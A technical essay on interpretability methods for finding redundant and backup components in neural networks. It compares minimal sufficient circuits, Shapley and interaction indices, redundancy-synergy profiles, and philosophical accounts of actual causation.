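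The toy network isn't monotone, since {1} works and {1, 2} doesn't. Hitting sets therefore don't give the necessary sets. Ablating component 2 in the whole network breaks it, even though {1} is intact and would work by itself.

In a monotone table the middle two notions coincide, and a single pruning pass finds a subset-minimal circuit. Without that assumption, the guarantees are weaker and take more computation. Hadad and colleagues show that a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the number of components. To guarantee local minimality, their method repeats the pruning pass until no component can be removed, and the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. For a model with 476 components, the binary search needs about ten tests, while repeated pruning could possibly need a couple of hundred thousand.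 Each test may also take a lot of computation, because they use verification software to prove that a circuit matches the network across a continuous region of inputs.

A circuit can also be stable without being the only one. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a discovery method on many random subsamples of the examples and keep only the components that it selects consistently. On language tasks including IOI, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy. But if the method selected B1 on half the subsamples and B2 on the other half, neither would be consistent enough, and the certified circuit would contain only A, which isn't sufficient. If the method always broke the tie in favour of B1, the procedure would certify B1 as part of the circuit and B2 as outside it only because of the tie-breaking rule.

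### How many circuits a small network contains

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether a behaviour has a unique circuit by using networks small enough to try every possibility. One network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly.

For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or more than 45,000 in all. When they repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates.

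They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which were small enough to search, contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts overstate the number of real alternatives because they include circuits with superfluous parts. The running example has three sufficient sets if we count {A, B1, B2}, but only two are minimal. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up study of similar networks, found that wider hidden layers gave significantly more equivalent circuits. It also found that simpler tasks led networks to use one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits, so having many circuits doesn't necessarily mean having many mechanisms.

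Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the sparsest circuit would solve the problem. They ask whether it makes sense to dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. In their experiments, sparsity didn't single out one explanation. The follow-up study found only a weak correlation between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

They treat two circuits for the same behaviour as incompatible explanations, since each puts the algorithm in a different place. For redundant components, this seems too pessimistic. {A, B1} and {A, B2} conflict only if a researcher presents each as the whole mechanism. Together they form a single explanation, "A and either B". It is harder to deal with multiple interpretations of one circuit, because listing more sets doesn't help decide between two accounts of what the same neurons compute.

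### Searching for all the minimal sets

Larger models have too many subsets to try them all, so Tsui and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its successful attempts. The program proposes sets of components, and a test called the verifier checks whether each set is sufficient.

Rewarding every sufficient set equally lets the program propose nearly everything, while rewarding smaller sets more makes it settle on the smallest one it finds. Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning (MWRL) instead judges proposals in groups. Assuming the table is monotone, if a set passes the test, every set containing it is also sufficient. MWRL gives each proposal credit for the sets that nobody would know to be sufficient without it.

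To measure this, Tsui and colleagues consider a random set that includes each component with probability 0.7. Suppose the program's candidate sets are {A, B1}, {A, B2} and {A, B1, B2}. The chance that the random set contains at least one of them is 0.637. If {A, B1} were removed from the list, that chance would fall to 0.49, so {A, B1} gets the difference, 0.147. {A, B2} gets the same. The full set gets nothing, because any random set that contains it also contains both pairs.

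This is the leave-one-out effect applied to proposals instead of components. Two identical proposals both get zero, which is useful here because a repeated proposal adds nothing to the list.

Tsui and colleagues first tested MWRL on logical formulas with 14 variables, whose minimal sufficient sets they could list in full. The formulas had 18.1 such sets on average. MWRL found 12.1 of them, about two thirds, and 76% of its successful proposals were minimal. The best competing method found 4.3, and a standard method with a penalty for size found 1.3.

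They then applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 448 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions in ten subjects from MMLU, a broad academic test. To test a set, they replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's output on another question from the same subject. The set passed if this changed the model's next-word probabilities by less than a fifth as much as replacing all the components did.

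MWRL found an average of 8.9 circuits per subject from which no single component could be removed. A pruning method that removes components greedily found one. Tsui and colleagues show the full results for three subjects:

| Circuits found | Median circuit size | Components used in any circuit | Components used in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

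Someone who saw only one of the 14 circuits in the first row would learn about roughly 55 components, but not that most of them are replaceable. The last column also limits how many components could be indispensable. In a monotone table, an indispensable component must appear in every sufficient set, so the first subject could have at most seven. It could have fewer, because the search may have missed a circuit that lacks some of those seven.

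However, the circuits fit the 12 questions used to find them much better than they fit new ones. On a scale where 1 means behaving like the full model and 0 means doing no better than replacing every component, a circuit had to score at least 0.8 to pass. On new questions from the same subjects, the MWRL circuits averaged 0.38 and the pruned circuits 0.42. Methods that ranked components and kept the top ones scored 0.15 or less. The MWRL circuits answered 21% of the new questions correctly, compared with 64% for the full model and 25% for guessing. Some of the variety among the circuits may therefore come from different ways of fitting those 12 questions.

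A bigger problem is that the table is far from monotone. Tsui and colleagues took circuits that had passed the test, added random components to them, and tested them again. They would all have passed if the table were monotone. Instead, 83% failed on Qwen3-1.7B and 56% failed on the larger Qwen3-8B, where the failures stayed close to the threshold.

Counting a set as sufficient if it contains any set that passes makes the table monotone and leaves the minimal sets unchanged. It also changes what "sufficient" means, because a network with exactly those components intact may not produce the behaviour. In most of the enlarged circuits, the original circuit is still there but something else interferes with it. Hitting sets then no longer show what an ablation would do to the network. They give the ways to break every circuit, but ablating a component that was cancelling out the interference might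 destroy the behaviour without breaking any circuit.

### Long lists and arbitrary thresholds

Even if a search finds every minimal sufficient set, the list can be too long to read. Suppose a behaviour has ten steps and either of two components can perform each step. A minimal sufficient set contains one component from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them. The minimal necessary sets are the ten pairs. Here the necessary sets describe the behaviour much better, and they directly identify which components can replace each other. Every component has a Shapley value of 1/20, so the Shapley values don't reveal the pairs.

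The list of minimal sufficient sets can also be the shorter one. If a network works whenever both members of any one of ten pairs are intact, it has ten minimal sufficient sets and 1,024 minimal necessary sets. A researcher could report whichever list is shorter, provided the table is monotone.

The lists of minimal sufficient sets and minimal necessary sets can both be long. If the behaviour occurs whenever at least five of ten components are intact, there are 252 minimal sufficient sets. Destroying the behaviour requires ablating six components, so there are 210 minimal necessary sets. The phrase "any five of the ten" summarises both lists, but someone has to notice the pattern first. The equal Shapley values of 1/10 at least suggest that the components play the same role.

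Lists also require a sharp line between success and failure. Suppose heads A, B1 and B2 add 3, 2 and 2 logits in favour of the right answer, and each adds the same amount whatever the others do. The minimal sufficient sets depend on how many logits the experimenter demands:

| Logits required | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 2 | {A}, {B1}, {B2} |
| 3 | {A}, {B1, B2} |
| 4 | {A, B1}, {A, B2}, {B1, B2} |
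| 5 | {A, B1}, {A, B2} |
| 6 or 7 | {A, B1, B2} |

At a threshold of 5, these three independent heads have the same minimal sufficient sets as the running example, in which B1 and B2 are useless without A. At a threshold of 3, they have those of its dual, in which either A alone or B1 and B2 together are enough. The Shapley values of the logit table are 3, 2 and 2, and they describe the heads completely because the heads' effects add up. A researcher who uses lists for a graded behaviour should therefore repeat the analysis at several thresholds, or check whether the components' effects are additive.

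Sometimes there is a natural threshold, such as whether the model gives the right answer. Requiring a circuit to recover 80% of the original behaviour is more arbitrary. If the total is 7 logits, the circuit would have to recover 5.6, so all three heads would seem essential even though the model might answer correctly with any one of them.

### Turning sets back into scores

A reader who needs a ranking can compute scores from the lists. The Deegan–Packel index, which John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed in 1978 to measure voting power, gives every minimal sufficient set an equal share of the credit and divides each share equally among the set's members. In the running example, {A, B1} and {A, B2} get 1/2 each. A gets half of each share, for a total of 1/2, and B1 and B2 get 1/4 each.

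These values equal the Owen values when B1 and B2 form a group, but the index doesn't require anyone to choose the groups. With k copies of B, A keeps its 1/2 and the copies divide the other half. But the index doesn't always cancel the effect of copying. If A and B are substitutes, copying B lowers A's credit just as it does under the Shapley value.

Bienvenu and colleagues propose a related family of scores for database facts. The simplest adds up 1/|M| for every minimal sufficient set M that contains the component, where |M| is the number of components in M. This gives A a score of 1 and the two B's 1/2 each. Dividing these scores by the number of minimal sufficient sets gives the Deegan–Packel values.

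Bienvenu and colleagues prove that this score is a Shapley value of a different table, in which v(S) is the number of minimal sufficient sets that S contains. For the running example, that table is ab₁ + ab₂, which leaves out the original formula's correction for double counting, −ab₁b₂. As a result, a behaviour with two intact routes is worth 2 points, even though it occurs only once. They consider it reasonable for the total to grow with the number of routes, and question why it should always be 1.

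Dropping the correction gives different scores for OR and AND. Each component scores 1 in the OR game, where it is sufficient by itself, and 1/2 in the AND game. The Deegan–Packel index divides by the number of minimal sufficient sets, so it gives each component 1/2 in both games.

The choice of weights is open to debate. If each minimal set M has weight 1/|M|, a component that belongs to three working pairs scores 1.5, more than the 1 scored by a component that works alone. Bienvenu and colleagues offer another weighting that always ranks the component with the smallest working set first. They see no conceptual reason to think such scores explain better than the ordinary Shapley value, but find them simpler because each minimal set's contribution doesn't depend on the others.

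These scores are also much easier to compute for databases, because listing all the minimal sets is practical for a large class of queries. In a language model, finding the sets takes most of the computation. An incomplete list also gives wrong scores. If the search finds only {A, B1}, A and B1 each get 1/2, and B2 gets zero.

Even with a complete list, the scores contain less information than the sets. The dual of the running example has the minimal sufficient sets {A} and {B1, B2}. Adding up 1/|M| gives A a score of 1 and each B a score of 1/2, as in the original. You therefore can't tell from the scores whether B1 and B2 replace each other or depend on each other.

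## What do interaction scores and redundancy profiles add?

Whether two components replace each other or depend on each other is a fact about the pair, so a natural remedy is to give the pair a score of its own. The simplest such score is the interaction:

I = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

| Game | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | ½ |
| ADDER with total 1 | 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 | ½ |
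| AND | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | ½ |

With two components, the interaction I equals either component's leave-one-out effect minus its standalone effect. It is also the shared dividend that the Shapley value splits in half. Since the Shapley value φ is the midpoint of the two effects, the standalone effect is φ − ½I and the leave-one-out effect is φ + ½I. In the OR game, these effects are 1 and 0. The interaction supplies the information that the Shapley value of ½ leaves out, so anyone who knows the interaction, both Shapley values and v(∅) can reconstruct all four rows of the table.

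MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, warn that a researcher who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero. In one example, a classifier recognises French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word barely changes its answer, but replacing all the words does change it. The paper measures how much of the output remains after subtracting the average output and each input's average contribution. If the experimenter draws the replacement values independently, the formula above gives this remainder, with resampling as the ablation method.

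One can also check for interactions with little compute by ablating several heads together and comparing the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. If the two differ, some of the heads must interact, but the check doesn't show which ones. If they match, there may be no interactions, or the interactions may cancel out.

### Two ways to misread the sign

In the OR game, ablating both components lowers the score by 1 point and ablating either alone doesn't lower it, so the joint drop exceeds the sum of the individual drops. Some papers use the word "redundancy" for the opposite pattern, in which the joint drop is smaller than the sum. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Zeroing two of its first-layer heads separately reduced the logit difference by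 a total of 2.244, but zeroing them together reduced it by only 0.732. The paper calls this pair the most strongly redundant.

The formula above gives the pair an interaction of +1.512, the same sign as an AND. Ablating at least one of the two heads alone must lower the score by 1.122 or more, so ablating the other as well restores some of the score. The damage overlaps, but neither head can replace the other. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) follows the same convention when it reports redundancy between attention heads and MLP blocks in a medical language model, based on a single unreplicated measurement.

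A negative interaction doesn't prove redundancy either. Suppose component 1 adds a point by itself, while component 2 adds nothing by itself but cancels component 1's point when both are intact. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, as in the OR game. The Shapley values distinguish the two games, because they are ½ and −½ here instead of ½ and ½ as in the OR game.

### Averaging over contexts

With more than two components, the interaction between i and j depends on the set S of other components left intact:

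Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

An interaction index averages these numbers. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens's Shapley interaction index gives every size of S the same total weight, and their Banzhaf version gives every set the same weight. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the two indices reduce to the Shapley and Banzhaf values for single components, but neither satisfies the efficiency axiom for interactions. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) restores efficiency by averaging over orders of the components, where S is the set of components before both i and j. If this index stops at pairs, each single component gets only its standalone effect.

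In the three-component example, these are the results:

| Pair | Interaction with the third component ablated | Interaction with it intact | Shapley index | Shapley–Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ⅔ |
| A and B2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ⅔ |
| B1 and B2 | 0 | −1 | −½ | −⅓ |

The signs correctly show that A works together with each B and that the B's can replace each other. The Shapley–Taylor scores also add up to 1, the value of the behaviour. In the dual, where either A alone or both B's are enough, each pair's Shapley interaction index has the opposite sign. The index therefore distinguishes a table from its dual whenever any pair has a non-zero score, which Shapley values never do.

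However, averaged interaction scores shrink toward zero as the number of copies grows. If any one of ten copies is enough, two of them interact only when the other eight are ablated, so their Shapley interaction index is −1/9 and their Banzhaf interaction index is −1/256. Ablating only those two would show no interaction. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing every pair this way is practical. It would detect the interaction between B1 and B2 in the running example, but not if there were another copy of B.

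### Terms labelled AND and OR

In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) describe a model's output as a sum of AND effects, which occur only if every input in a set is present, and OR effects, which occur if any of them is. The OR game is then a single OR effect of 1, with no correction for double counting. They prove that the Shapley value divides each effect of either kind equally among the inputs in its set. A list of the effects before this division would therefore show directly whether a pair is an AND or an OR.

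The same table has many such descriptions, and Zheng and colleagues prefer the one whose effects have the smallest total size. That picks out the single OR effect in the OR game, but it doesn't settle the running example, which has two equally good descriptions:

- an AND of A and B1, plus an AND of A and B2, minus an AND of all three
- A alone, plus an OR of B1 and B2, minus an OR of all three

The choice of description affects their measure of a group's importance, which counts only effects that involve the whole group. The group {B1, B2} gets −2/3 under the first description and 1/3 under the second.

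### Three-way XOR

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single signed number for each pair of components can't distinguish unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. Contributions are synergistic when components achieve more together than separately. The proof uses a model that takes three random bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. It replaces each missing bit with a random one, so the average output is ½ unless all three bits are known.

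Two of the bits have no interaction when the third is missing. When the third is present, their interaction is +½ if the output is 1 and −½ if the output is 0. The Shapley index averages the interactions with and without the third bit, which gives +¼ or −¼. A positive score is usually read as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, so the bits would be called redundant on half of all inputs, even though each bit is useless without the other two.

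Another claim in the theorem is that "faithful" indices such as Shapley–Taylor give every pair a score of zero. This is true if the researcher computes the index up to triples. The interaction then appears in the triple's own score of ±½, so a reader who looks only at pairs will miss it. The claim is wrong if the researcher stops at pairs. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) explains that the highest-order Shapley–Taylor scores also absorb the interactions of larger sets. In this case, each pair gets ±1/6.

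The sign changes partly because Aghilar and colleagues apply the pair indices to the model's output, while they apply their own method to its squared error. If the pair indices also used the reduction in squared error, every pair would score +¼ on every input, which correctly indicates synergy. The scores would still be ambiguous, because three separate pairwise ANDs worth ¼ each would produce the same scores. Aghilar and colleagues say that the theorem covers a particular kind of table and is not a general impossibility result.

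They repeated the comparison on trained networks and report that their method recovered up to 411 times as much signal as the pair indices. Scores of ±¼ on individual inputs would make that ratio about 2. Positive and negative scores probably cancelled out in an average, so the 411 is a poor measure of how badly pair scores do on any one input.

### A profile for each component

Their alternative, Stochastic Hi-Fi, gives each component three numbers, based on its smallest, standalone and largest marginal contributions:

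- Uniqueness (U) is the smallest marginal contribution.
- Redundancy (R) is the standalone effect minus the smallest contribution.
- Synergy (S) is the largest contribution minus the standalone effect.

The three add up to the largest contribution. The idea comes from *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024), whose method, Hi-Fi, fits a new model for each set of features. Aghilar and colleagues keep the trained network fixed and replace the missing parts, so you can read their profile directly from an ablation table.

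| Component | Standalone effect | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one in the OR game | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one in the ADDER game with total 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Either one in the AND game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A in the three-component example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 or B2 in the three-component example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The profile works on the two-component games but fails on the running example. B1's redundancy score is 0 because B1 does nothing without A, so it has no standalone effect for B2 to make redundant. Worse, A and B1 have identical profiles, even though the behaviour requires A but not B1. Their Shapley values do differ, at 2/3 for A and 1/6 for B1.

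*Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025) identifies a feature's synergistic partners as the features present when its contribution is largest, and its redundant partners as those present when its contribution is smallest. For B1, this correctly picks out A as the synergistic partner. It doesn't single out B2 as the redundant partner, because B1 contributes nothing to a set containing B2 and also nothing to the empty set.

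Aghilar and colleagues' scores for pairs do better. A pair's synergy is its largest positive interaction in any context, and its redundancy is the size of its largest negative one. B1 and B2 have a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0, because their interaction is −1 once A is present. A and B1 have a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 0. These scores also don't shrink as the number of copies grows. Any two of ten interchangeable components still have a redundancy of 1.

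However, an extreme may depend on a single row, which a random sample of rows could easily miss. For example, an experimenter can find the redundancy between two of ten copies only by testing them with the other eight ablated and everything the two rely on intact.

In a test with known answers, the method also recovered redundancy worst. Aghilar and colleagues trained networks on eight features, including one redundant pair, one synergistic pair and one synergistic triple. The estimates correlated with the true roles at 0.978 for uniqueness and 0.912 for synergy between pairs, but at only 0.261 for redundancy between pairs and 0.185 for the redundancy of single features. The original Hi-Fi also favours unique information over redundancy, but for a different reason. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) proves that, for two sources of information, Hi-Fi reports the least redundancy and synergy, and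 the most unique information, of any decomposition without negative parts.

### Ten heads from the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They chose ten heads with five different roles and measured all 1,024 combinations. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over 30 corrupted sentences, and scored each combination by its logit difference on 30 prompts. They did this for five sets of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one processor.

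Three of the roles come before the name-movers. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads both detect that a name has appeared before, and S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name-movers away from the repeated name. A second analysis covered all 26 heads of the circuit. These are the average scores for some kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
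|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name-movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

The paper describes pairs with the same role as "redundancy-dominated" in its captions and reports in its appendix that this prediction held. But in the ten-head results, synergy outweighs redundancy for both name-movers and S-inhibition heads, and the paper elsewhere calls the S-inhibition pairs mildly synergy-dominated. With 26 heads, redundancy is slightly ahead for both roles, but the name-mover average now includes a fourth head. A full table for 26 heads would have about 67 million rows, so the extremes probably come from a sample.

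The clearest redundancy among the ten heads is between duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5. Their average synergy is zero to three decimal places, so their interaction was hardly ever positive across the 256 contexts. Redundancy makes sense here because both heads detect the repeated name. The effect is modest, averaging no more than about 0.23 logits, compared with the intact model's preference of about 3.5 logits for the right name.

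The synergy results contain another inconsistency. The strongest single pair, an induction head and an S-inhibition head, has a reported net score (synergy minus redundancy) of 0.193, but the four pairs of that kind average 0.380. The strongest pair can't score below the average of its group.

The scores for single heads need even more care because they can include interference as well as duplication. Name-mover 9.6 has a redundancy of 1.368, by far the highest of the ten, but its standalone effect is only 0.153. The rest of the score comes from its worst context, where restoring the head lowers the logit difference by 1.214. A perfectly redundant component would add nothing in its worst context, so any redundancy above the standalone effect measures interference, not duplication. Aghilar and colleagues take the negative value as a sign that 9.6 is a backup, although Wang and colleagues had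 identified it as one of the three main name-movers. In the 26-head analysis, the highest redundancy score, 3.068, belongs to a head that adds 1.05 logits by itself and subtracts 2.02 in its worst context.

Their main claim for the method is that it reveals heads "invisible to activation patching". But their patching score is the standalone effect, measured with the other nine heads ablated. Ablating a single head in the intact model measures its leave-one-out effect, which could be large for the same heads. The standalone effect also depends on which heads the experimenter includes. For name-mover 9.9, it was −0.05 in the ten-head analysis and −0.53 in the 26-head one.

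*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) offers broader evidence that synergy matters for behaviour. It ranks heads (in one model, larger units called experts) by how far their synergy exceeds their redundancy. In four open models, ablating the most synergistic units first changed the output more than ablating units in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also did more damage than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. This fits the idea that redundant heads have substitutes, but disrupting a whole redundant group should do as much harm as disrupting an irreplaceable component. Either the substitutes were outside the disrupted group, or heads with high measured redundancy can't necessarily replace each other.

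### MinShap and the smallest contribution

Uniqueness, the first number in the profile, is the quantity that Zheng and Raskutti's MinShap uses to select features. It is zero for both components of the OR game, so MinShap selects neither.

Zheng and Raskutti prove that, under null monotonicity, a component's smallest contribution is zero exactly when its leave-one-out effect is zero. With a complete and exact table, MinShap therefore selects the same components as ablating them one at a time. The OR game satisfies null monotonicity, since a component that adds nothing to some set never adds anything to a larger one. But it violates a separate assumption, that there is only one smallest sufficient set. Either component alone is such a set, and a method that judges each component separately cannot choose between them.

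MinShap's advantage over leave-one-out is that it selects features more consistently when data are noisy. Zheng and Raskutti ran simulations with 20 features and measured how much the selected features overlapped from one run to the next. For a mostly linear model, the average overlap was 98% for MinShap and 71% for leave-one-out. For a more complex model, it was 78% for MinShap and 74% for leave-one-out. This advantage matters less for ablation, which involves no retraining.

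In the three-component example, null monotonicity fails because A contributes only when a B is present. All three components have a minimum of 0, so MinShap selects none of them, while leave-one-out would find A.

Zheng and Raskutti consider null monotonicity plausible for circuits made of separate modules that behave almost independently under ablation. They caution that it may fail when circuits have strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or "dynamic reconfiguration under ablation", and they leave tests on large neural networks to future work. Those exceptions cover most cases where someone would want to test a network for redundancy.

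## Can ablation tell two active components from one held in reserve?

If a network changes how it works under ablation, a component can affect the results in the ablation table even if it does nothing in the intact network. In the three-component example, B1 and B2 might both turn A's information into the right output on every input, which philosophers call overdetermination. Alternatively, B2 might read B1's output and stay inactive unless that output is missing. This is preemption, because B1 acts before B2 is needed.

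### Two mechanisms with the same table

Keep A intact, and let x₁ and x₂ be the on-off variables for B1 and B2. Let w₁ be 1 if B1 writes the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise w₂ for B2. In both networks, w₁ = x₁ and the behaviour occurs if w₁ or w₂ is 1. They differ only in the rule for B2:

- Overdetermination: w₂ = x₂
- Preemption: w₂ = x₂(1 − w₁)

| Intact, besides A | Overdetermination: w₁, w₂ | Score | Preemption: w₁, w₂ | Score |
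|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| B2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| B1 and B2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

B2 behaves differently between the two networks only in the last row, where the score is 1 in both. With A ablated, every score is 0 in both networks, so their scores match in all eight rows of the three-component example.

Anything calculated from the table alone must therefore be the same for both networks, including Shapley and Banzhaf values, minimal sufficient sets, interaction scores, and asymmetric values for a fixed order. The table also fits a network in which B1 is the backup for B2, so it doesn't show which component is in reserve, if either is.

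Scoring logits instead of accuracy sometimes distinguishes the two mechanisms. The two heads that each add 2 logits when 1 is enough add 4 together if both always write, which makes the logit table an ADDER. They add only 2 together if one is a perfect backup, which makes it an OR, although the accuracy table is the same in both cases. But an OR table in logits doesn't prove that one component is in reserve, because both might feed a later component that reaches its maximum output even if only one of them is active.

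The more general remedy is to look at what B2 does in the intact run. That isn't enough by itself either. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same local effect on the output and the same leave-one-out effect. A researcher needs both kinds of evidence:

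| B2 is | Writes the answer in the intact run? | Sustains the behaviour without B1? |
|---|---|---|
| an active duplicate | yes | yes |
| a backup | no | yes |
| irrelevant | no | no |

It can be hard to judge whether a real head's output counts as "writing the answer", since later components may ignore some of it. A more direct test is to ablate B1 while freezing B2's output at its value from the intact run. The behaviour survives under overdetermination, because the frozen B2 still writes the answer, but disappears under preemption, because the frozen B2 doesn't write it. The ablation table doesn't include this experiment, since a frozen component is neither intact nor ablated. Gong and colleagues use such a test on the backup heads of the IOI circuit.

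### Why simple counterfactual tests fail

Ablating one component at a time relies on the counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's version, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and wouldn't happen without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this theory without paying enough attention to its known problems.

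In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so by Lewis's test the breaking depends on neither. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's arrives after the bottle has shattered, the test gives the same result, although Suzy clearly broke the bottle.

Mueller describes two neurons that each push a third neuron's activation close to its maximum. Suppose the activation follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off near 1. The input is −4 when neither neuron is active and rises by 8 for each one that is. The activation is then about 0.02 with neither neuron, 0.98 with one and 1 with both. Ablating one neuron lowers the activation by about 0.02, while ablating both lowers it by 0.98. A researcher who keeps only components with large individual effects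 would discard both neurons.

Two neurons could look interchangeable even if they detect different things. In another of Mueller's examples, one component responds to geographical terms, another to political terms, and both help a third to predict country names. If every question contained both kinds of term, the first two components could seem to do the same job. More varied questions might reveal the difference, which is why Mueller recommends diverse data.

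Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and suggests that simple ablation would find the component that normally acts but miss its backup. This is true only if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. With a perfect backup, ablating the normally active component, B1, leaves the score at 1, so the test misses B1 too, just as it misses Suzy.

Large models have too many combinations of components to test them all, so Mueller suggests greedy searches over sets, as well as ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones. A component would count as a cause if ablating it damages the behaviour or injecting high activations into it produces the behaviour. Injection would find both B's in the OR game, but it would find B2 whether B2 was already active or in reserve. It therefore improves the list of candidates without showing which mechanism the network uses.

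Mueller also recommends recording how components affect one another, even where the output doesn't change, which is more useful for that purpose. His example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save his life. Likewise, ablating B1 in the preemption network changes B2's output but not the score, whereas in the overdetermined network it changes neither.

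Mueller argues that even if a manageable search misses only a few components, the omissions would be systematic, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. He concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several causes usually add up, and when they do, each cause has a measurable effect of its own.

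### Causes and parts of causes

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to repair the counterfactual test so that it gives sensible answers about the rocks. The best-known attempt is by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then proposed a simpler version. In that version, one or more events together are an actual cause of an outcome if

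- the events and the outcome all happened;
- there are some other variables (possibly none) such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change the events, the outcome no longer happens; and
- no smaller part of the group meets these conditions.

The older definitions also allow other variables to take values they didn't actually have. In the OR game, we can therefore suppose B2 is ablated, which makes the behaviour depend on B1. The same argument works for B2, so each component is a cause. The modified definition doesn't allow this, because B2 was in fact intact. Under it, only the pair counts as a cause, and each component is part of that cause. In the AND game, all three definitions make each component a cause, since ablating either one destroys the behaviour.

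The modified definition therefore distinguishes OR from AND, which Halpern considers an advantage. He also sees some merit in the older view that each of two sufficient events is a cause on its own.

None of the definitions can separate overdetermination from preemption if the only variables are the switches x₁ and x₂ and the final score. Halpern (2014) makes the general point in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that to argue that one event rather than another was the cause, we need a variable whose value depends on which of them it was. In a murder trial, this might be the side on which the bullet entered the body. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle, and the corresponding variables in the network are w₁ and w₂.

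Under preemption, w₂ is 0 in the intact run. If we hold it there and ablate B1, the behaviour disappears, so B1 is a cause by the modified definition. Holding variables at their intact values can't make the behaviour depend on B2 in the same way, because B1 writes the answer whether or not B2 is intact. B2 is therefore neither a cause nor part of one. Under overdetermination, w₂ is 1 in the intact run, and if we hold it there, the behaviour continues when B1 is ablated.

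| | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| AND | each is a cause | each is a cause |
| Overdetermination | each is a cause | each is part of a cause |
| Preemption, with B2 in reserve | only B1 is a cause | only B1 is a cause |

The older definitions reach the last verdict for a different reason. They let us ablate B1 to make the behaviour depend on B2, but they also require the behaviour to persist when we return intermediate variables to their actual values, and it disappears when we return w₂ to 0.

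Adding variables to a causal model can change what counts as a cause. Halpern considers a forest fire for which either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough, and both occurred. If we add a variable for "match but no lightning" and say that the fire occurs if there is lightning or this variable is 1, then only the lightning is a cause. Halpern defends this result because the choice of variables reflects what the modeller cares about. Adding such a variable to a model of a network would be a mistake, because an experimenter who defined one as "B2 writes the answer and B1 doesn't" could turn overdetermination into preemption without learning anything about the network. The variables should be quantities that the network computes, such as the output of each head.

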